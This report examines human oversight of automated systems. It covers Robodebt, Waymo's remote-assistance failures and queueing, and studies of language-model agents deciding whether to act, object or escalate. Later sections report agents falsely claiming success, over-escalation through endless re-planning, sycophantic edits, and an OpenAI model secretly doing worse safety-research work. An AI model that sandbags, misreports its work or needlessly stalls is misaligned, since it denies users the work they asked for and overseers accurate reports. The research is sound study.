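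Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The experiments with doctors suggest that people with all these abilities will still miss many errors. The Act might not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI probably excludes software that only carries out a fixed calculation written by people.

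Human review of each case would not have been enough either. In 2015, before the online system was ready, Human Services ran a version of the scheme with staff handling the cases. They followed the same rule, and the use of averaging rose sharply. A reviewer who could only check whether the software applied the rule correctly would have approved the woman's $5,850 debt.

An explanation might have helped her more. Robodebt's notices did not show how the department had calculated each debt. If hers had stated that the department assumed she earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, she could have seen the mistake at once.

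## Driverless cars that ask remote staff for help

The people Robodebt harmed had to find its mistakes themselves. Some automated systems instead refer uncertain cases to a person. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, does this. When one of its cars encounters a confusing situation, such as an obstacle blocking its lane, it can send a question to staff who may be thousands of miles away.

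The arrangement works only if staff answer correctly and in time. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked questions faster than staff could answer, and some stopped in the road. A few weeks later in Austin, Texas, a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### Advice rather than remote driving

Waymo described the process in a February 2026 letter to a US senator, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026):

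1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question, along with a view from its sensors. It may ask even when it could confidently go ahead.
2. The question goes to an available agent who has trained for that type of request.
3. The agent answers it or suggests a path, for instance around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show, and uses or rejects it.

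The car keeps driving itself throughout and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance, so even a short signal delay matters. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo says it has never driven its cars remotely. Its nearest equivalent lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, and as of February the company had used this only in training. Tesla allows its staff to take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

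According to Waymo's letter *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A signal took about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 0.25 seconds for centres abroad. The letter puts the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds." By November the fleet had apparently grown to 4,488 vehicles, based on a recall that seems to cover all of it (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). With 70 agents on duty, that would be one for every 64 cars, though Waymo may have hired more since February.

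These ratios don't show whether the staff can cope, because that depends on how often the cars ask for help. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often they do.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it began operating, and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

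SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's submission to state regulators, states that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. (Some reports mistook 1,593 for the number of cars.) The car eventually moved on in 96% of cases, and somebody had to retrieve it in the rest.

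The stalled cars also got in the way of the emergency services:

- One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Others obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The city received reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

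Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's representatives would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" alerts directly to its software.

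San Francisco asked the regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A state law required companies to have a person answering calls from emergency services within 30 seconds by July 2026, but it does not address unanswered requests from the cars to remote staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

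### Why staffing for an average day fails

A service that normally answers in seconds can break down. Suppose a company has 600 cars, each car asks one question an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each question. An average of ten questions arrive each minute, enough to keep five agents busy. The company has eight agents on duty, who can answer 16 questions a minute.

On a normal day the questions are independent, since one car meeting a fallen branch doesn't make another more likely to meet a badly parked lorry. More than 16 questions arrive in only about one of every 37 minutes, and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under two seconds.

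Then the power fails and every car has the same problem. Each car now sends a question after every 15 minutes of driving, so 40 questions arrive in the first minute and the agents answer 16. The queue keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because waiting cars do not send new questions. It levels off when 360 cars are standing still and 240 are moving, because 240 moving cars send 16 questions a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer.

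With *N* cars, *T* minutes of driving between questions and *c* answers a minute, the time a car spends stopped for each question settles at about:

*N*/*c* − *T*

Here that is 600/16 − 15, or 22.5 minutes.

| | Normal day, 8 agents | Power cut, 8 agents | Power cut, 24 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a minute if every car is moving | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Questions the agents can answer a minute | 16 | 16 | 48 |
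| Typical wait | Under 2 seconds | About 22 minutes | About 2 seconds |

The cars ask for help four times as often, and the wait for a response grows from seconds to more than 20 minutes. Average response times from normal days would not show this. The same thing could happen to the remote nurses who screen hospital alerts if a faulty software update set off every ward's alarms at once.

Waymo's agents serve several cities, which helps when an emergency affects only one of them but would not help if a software fault affected the whole fleet.

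### More staff or fewer questions

In the example, tripling the staff solves the problem, but the extra agents have to start almost immediately, because about 175 cars would already be waiting after ten minutes. Paying 16 people to stand by for a rare emergency is expensive, so a company might train other employees to help at short notice.

Reducing the number of questions may be cheaper. If better software removed just over 60% of them, the original eight agents could keep up. Waymo's update on power cuts takes this approach. A company could also apply one answer to many cars, so that an agent who confirms that the lights are out across a district answers hundreds of questions at once. But a wrong answer would also reach hundreds of cars.

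The company can also take cars off the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Cars have to be withdrawn early. Waymo reported suspending its San Francisco service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m. Cars already out still have to park or get back through the same dark junctions.

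### What a car should do when nobody answers

No realistic number of staff can guarantee an answer, so the car needs a safe default action for each question. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. When staff are backlogged, the connection still works, so the car also needs a limit on how long it waits for a reply.

A car that waits in its lane can block an ambulance, even though waiting may seem cautious. Pulling over is usually better for a single car, though hundreds of cars may not find enough space. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each one as independent.

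Another option, based on the escalation formula from the start of this report, is to let a car act without an answer at a lower level of confidence when the queue is long, because asking then means a longer wait. If the traffic lights at a junction are out, the car can proceed cautiously as at a four-way stop. But it should stay put by default at a school bus, where a mistake could kill a child and waiting does little harm.

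### The wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the investigators' preliminary account of what happened next:

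1. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No."
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same mistake. But the Waymo had responded correctly before it asked for help, and asking made the outcome worse.

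The preliminary account does not explain why the agent said no. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain this case.

Most of the earlier incidents that Waymo investigated had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator in December, describes a software fault. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and knew of no collisions. It corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

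The correction required the car to stay still for a school bus with its signals on. It probably could not have prevented the January incident, because the agent had told the car that this was not a school bus with its signals on.

The incidents continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was much longer, so this does not show that the fix made the cars worse. Bot Mutiny (2026) reports that the total is withheld from the public filing and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents, including another on 25 March. Koopman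 expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### What an answer should be able to authorise

Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice is that the car can reject it. Markey's office argues that the January incident casts doubt on this. The safeguard is probably stronger when the car's own sensors can reveal the mistake. For example, a car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when it requests help with whether a bus's signals are active, it does so because its software is uncertain, so it has less basis for rejecting the answer.

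It still should not discard its own evidence. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus is loading children, and its agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters:

- 900 buses are loading, and agents wrongly answer "no" for 45 of them.
- 100 buses are not loading, and agents correctly answer "no" for 95 of them.

Of the 140 "no" answers, 45 are wrong, so after a "no" there is still a 32% chance that children are boarding. A car that combined the answer with its own estimate would wait, rather than treat "no" as final and drive past. These figures are invented because Waymo has not published its car's confidence level or how often its agents are right.

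A car could therefore accept a single answer that makes it more cautious, but require further evidence before it leaves a stop that protects children. It could wait until its sensors show that the stop arms have folded away, or ask a second agent. In the example, a second "no" would reduce the chance that children are boarding to about 2%, if the two agents made their mistakes independently. Two people who see the same unclear image might well make the same mistake, so the second agent should at least see a fresh view and not be told the first agent's answer.

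If a bus broke down with its lights flashing, such a limit would leave nobody able to release the waiting car, which would then become an obstacle itself. A senior agent could have the authority to release it after reviewing live video. This would use more staff time, but such cases should be rare enough not to create a queue of their own.

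## Language-model agents that must choose between acting, objecting and asking

Waymo's cars request help with situations on the road, but they don't question the passenger's choice of trip. An *agent* built on a language model takes instructions in ordinary language and can run code, edit files or send messages. When an instruction looks doubtful, the agent can carry it out, object to it, or ask what the user meant.

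Language models are inconsistent in choosing whether to act, object or ask. They differ widely in how readily they hand over a decision, and they often go along with mistaken users. Attempts to make them more critical can lead them to challenge people who are right.

### Predict first, then act or escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the escalation threshold from the costs of an error and a review, also tested how eight language models behave when they face that choice. They used records of real human decisions, so they knew the right answers:

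- whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking
- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether reviewers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer rated higher

In each test, the model first read a case and predicted the human decision, giving a one-sentence reason. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Most cases included an *accuracy signal*, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. Comparing cases with different accuracy figures showed how reliable a prediction had to be before a model acted on it.

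Every model escalated less often as the accuracy rose, but the models switched from escalating to acting at very different levels of accuracy. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find what they call its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows how many times worse than a review an error would have to be for that threshold to make sense, calculated by using their cost formula in reverse.

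| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right.

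The other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, because nobody had told the models how to weigh errors against the burden of review. But a company that switched from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get a system that hands over far fewer decisions, without anyone having decided that it should. Caution also did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

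The researchers then removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a signal, and had also escalated 30% when the signal gave an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

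GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated, with an average self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments, errors that a company checking only the average would have missed.

The 66% is a rough figure. The method is indirect and assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the signal, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

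### Telling a model what a mistake costs

The researchers next tried to change the thresholds. They told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
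| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped the Qwen model much, but together they added almost 17 points. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong, though a person could solve the problem by comparing the stated accuracy with 75%.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice at least 98% of the time in every test, including the film ratings, which the training had left out.

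Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%, and even that overstates its ability. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly from there. The tests used six ratios of error cost to review cost, from 2 to 50. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold for acting is 50%, so any accuracy from 75% to 85% leads the model to act. If an error costs eight times as much or more, the threshold is at least 87.5%, so any accuracy in the same range leads it to escalate. At those ratios the model could do well without knowing anything about the case. At a ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

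### Where would the accuracy figure come from?

In the experiment, the signal came from thousands of past cases with known outcomes. A bank has such records for loans, but an agent reorganising a company's files or writing a new piece of software usually doesn't, because nobody has done the same task many times and recorded which attempts failed. The trained model had learned the easy part of the problem, which was comparing a reliable accuracy figure with a threshold. An organisation that had such a figure for every case could do this in one line of ordinary code.

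An agent could instead estimate its accuracy by checking its own work, but coding agents do this badly. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave them chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains, because mistakes they had not noticed became the basis for everything that followed. Agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. A single outside message saying that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message did not.

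*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests why agents miss these mistakes. It tested an agent on business software, where faulty code produced an error message immediately but a poor business decision usually produced none. The agent almost always reported success. In one case, the agent made up a rule that LED boards belong in the fridge if they are damaged, and wrote working code to apply it. An agent has no reason to ask for help when everything it can observe suggests that the task went well.

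### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on these tasks and users interrupted it in 7.1%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

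As users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. The share of sessions without step-by-step approval rose from roughly 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced users, and interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

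The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
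| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

Seeing a problem with the user's plan was not among the agent's common reasons for stopping. It may have raised some objections while offering a choice of approaches, or without stopping work. The categories are also approximate, because Claude itself sorted the sessions and privacy rules prevented staff from reading them to check.

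Anthropic can't tell from these counts whether the agent asked at the right moments. It would need to know how often the agent would have guessed wrongly if it had not asked, and how often it guessed wrongly without asking.

Some questions that agents ask are plainly unnecessary. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes "over-escalation" in its classification of how delegating work to agents goes wrong. One user wanted an agent to tidy up the code of a small service. The agent produced a plan and waited for approval, but each time the user clicked to continue, it produced another version of the plan.

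### Approving almost everything

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command. This *permission prompt* is a soft stop. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

Most commands are harmless, so such a high rate does not prove that users are careless. To test their attention, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

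The decline is consistent with alert fatigue. However, the testers were working in an environment set up for the study and had less to lose than developers whose own projects are at risk, so real users may be more careful. Real users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to questions about the direction of the work than to requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections will only reflect a preference for a different approach.

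Anthropic used the study to support a change to its product. Since August 2026, an automated check has reviewed commands instead of the user by default for individual subscribers and teams. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so also asking a person about every command would have stopped very few more. But Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may review these changes better if they see a few important prompts instead of hundreds of trivial ones, though the study did not test that.

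### Escalation designs that remain mostly untested

*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes four layers of self-assessment to help medical AI decide when to involve a person. Three layers look for uncertain predictions, advice that does not fit the clinical context, and ethical problems, and the fourth enforces human command. Any layer could send a case to a clinician. Roy leaves testing in real clinical settings to future work.

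*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that could allow or block an agent's action, pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or undo it. Tallam built the part that applies the rules and showed that it reaches decisions within microseconds and keeps records that reveal tampering. These results do not show that the rules would escalate the right cases or that people would respond to them well. Tallam has not yet tested the whole system with a working agent.

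In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research on agents up to the end of August 2026. They found better evidence for the growing range of actions agents can take than for their ability to recover from mistakes, stay within their authority or have their work independently verified.

### Answering a question that rests on a mistake

A model that is sure of its answer may still need to object if the user's question assumes something false. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 585 questions that a cancer patient or relative might ask. In one, a 70-year-old woman has advanced lymphoma, her companions have told her that she will get no treatment at that stage, and her child asks what to expect. A good reply would explain that advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. The reply shown in the paper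 described palliative care instead.

GPT-5 fully corrected the false belief in 42.1% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0%. These rates probably understate how often the models would correct ordinary mistakes, because the researchers used AI to write the questions and kept ones that an earlier model had failed.

For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 real questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. In each case, the clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They tested five models on 100 of these questions, measuring separately whether a model corrected a false assumption and whether it accepted one by giving the requested advice anyway.

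| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Went along with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The GPT-5 figures add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 replies did both. In one example, a 67-year-old woman on insulin wants to remove a splinter from her red toe. Foot infections are dangerous for people with diabetes, so she needs to see a doctor promptly. GPT-5 warned her not to try if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Doctors examined ten replies in which GPT-5 corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction made up 5% or less of the text. Such a warning identifies the problem but is easy to overlook, like the flight engineer's remarks on United 173.

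Sambara and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models to identify any false assumptions before answering barely changed how often GPT-5 went along with them (73% to 72%) and reduced Claude's rate only a little (60% to 55%). Giving the models the clinician's own list of the patient's false assumptions reduced the rates to 60% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude. Even when told of the mistake, the models often gave advice that depended on it. The researchers suggest that training is partly responsible, because it rewards models for answering the question as asked and often relies on the judgement of the person who asked it.

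GPT-5 helped to select the questions and also scored the replies, which could have biased the results. However, its scores agreed with doctors' in 93% of a sample, and using a Claude model as the judge instead gave similar results. The study can't show whether models do worse than doctors in general, because it included only questions whose premise a clinician had corrected.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and some newer models may object more readily. Arena, which compares AI models, describes BullshitBench, a test in which more than 80 models received 100 nonsensical questions from medicine and four other fields. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the questions far more often than other companies' models did, which suggests that training makes a large difference. Three AI judges, one of them a Claude model, scored the responses and agreed only about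 80% of the time.

### What more objections cost

It is hard to make a model object more often without making it object to everything. Zhu and colleagues used software to find wording for a warning that would make models watch for false beliefs. They also added a monitor to a team of GPT-4o agents that discuss each case while playing doctors. They then tested both remedies on 150 further questions that doctors had confirmed contained no false belief.

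| | False beliefs corrected | Valid questions left unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the warning | 88% | 68% |
| Team of agents | 2% | 90% |
| Team of agents with a monitor | 81% | 35% |

With the monitor, the agents found false beliefs in most questions that had none. The warning also lowered Gemini's scores on ordinary medical tests, for instance from 92% to 85% on a test based on medical licensing exams.

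The warning leads Gemini to correct the false belief in 47 more of every 100 questions that contain one, but also to wrongly challenge 28 more of every 100 valid questions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the warning does more good than harm only when more than 28/(28 + 47), or about 37%, of questions contain a false belief.

The real share of questions that contain a false belief is probably much lower. Sambara and colleagues found their 1,103 questions among 33,090, or one in 30. At that rate, in 3,000 questions, the warning would correct 47 more false beliefs and wrongly challenge 812 more valid questions. To justify the warning, missing a false belief would have to be about 17 times as bad as challenging a valid question. It is far worse than that when someone is about to give up a treatment that could cure them, but many misconceptions are less serious. The estimate is rough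 because it combines two different sets of questions.

Models can object more often without raising more false alarms. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one in each pair rested on a flawed premise. The models caught 49.45% of the flawed requests and wrongly criticised only 0.55% of the sound ones. If one request in 30 was flawed, about three-quarters of their objections would be right, a much higher share than for most of the hospital alarms. They still missed about half of the flaws, so they could reasonably object more often. But recommendations are less demanding than medicine, where the mistake may be a single detail in a long patient history.

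### When the user wrongly rejects good work

Users can also be wrong when they object to an agent's work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested coding agents with mistaken complaints about code that worked. Depending on the model, the agents made unnecessary changes after 56% to 80% of these complaints, and some of the changes broke the code.

The remedy was to have the agent record its tests and their results before it read the user's reply. The agent could then ask for an example of the failure instead of rewriting code that had passed. This reduced the share of mistaken complaints that led to unnecessary changes to between 23% and 50%. One model's task completion rate also rose from 55% to 70%. Telling an agent to stand firm was not a good substitute, because agents given that instruction performed badly when the user reported a real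 bug in an unfinished part.

Physicians in the heart-sound study did no better when they had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. The coding agents had an advantage because their record included test results as well as a first impression. An agent that can record only its opinion, such as one advising a patient, may benefit less.

### How Anthropic wants Claude to disagree

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that it uses in training to shape their behaviour. The constitution permits Claude to disagree with the people who give it instructions, including Anthropic itself. Claude may:

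- raise its concerns in the conversation
- propose an alternative
- ask for further authorisation
- decline to take part

If someone with the necessary authority has given Claude a channel for reporting a certain kind of problem, Claude may also use that channel. For now, the constitution essentially rules out reporting a user to outsiders without such permission.

It also requires Claude to object openly. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but it must not deliberately do poor work while pretending to do its best. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. In many of these cases, an open refusal would arguably have been right.

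The constitution advises Claude to raise doubts before a task begins if possible, because a half-finished job can do more harm than one that was completed or never started. Waiting for a reply during a long task can waste hours, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing with other work, or make choices that the user can reverse later. According to the constitution, a pause is most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

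These rules give Claude less power than the two-challenge rule gives a junior pilot. Claude can refuse to continue, but believing the user is wrong does not entitle it to take over. Anthropic imposes this restriction because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody has detected.

A model's written rules are not evidence of how it behaves. The Reddit study can't show whether the new constitution has made Claude object more clearly, because it tested a version of Claude that came out before the constitution.

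### Which human barriers have a counterpart in models

Research on nurses, pilots and surgical teams has identified several reasons why people fail to raise a concern. Some of these reasons have close counterparts in language models.

| Barrier in people | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Failing to notice the problem | Yes. Models miss many false premises and their own coding mistakes. |
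| Uncertainty about being right | Partly. Models misjudge their accuracy, but more often by overestimating it. |
| Deference to someone senior | Yes. Models tend to go along with the user, whatever the user's expertise. |
| Not knowing whom to tell | Yes, if the software gives the agent nobody to contact except the user. |
| Belief that speaking up is useless | Not from experience, unless the model keeps a record of earlier conversations. |
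| Fear of punishment or embarrassment | No direct counterpart. A model has no job, licence or professional reputation to lose. |

Training could produce something similar to the last two. If human raters mark a model down for objecting, later versions may object less, even though no individual copy faces reprisal.

Because the causes differ, remedies that work on people may not work on models. In the surgical simulation, students spoke up far more often when the surgeon invited their opinion than when he or she discouraged it. The nearest equivalent in the Reddit study, an instruction to look for false assumptions, had almost no effect on how often GPT-5 went along with them. But in the cancer study, adding one monitor made a system that had objected to almost nothing object to most valid questions, a larger effect than any workshop for nurses or anaesthetists has had.

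Models are much easier to test than people. The surgical experiments included only wrong orders. A developer can give a model thousands of pairs of sound and flawed instructions before anyone relies on it, as *RPCBench* did on a smaller scale, and count how often the model misses an error and how often it wrongly contradicts someone.
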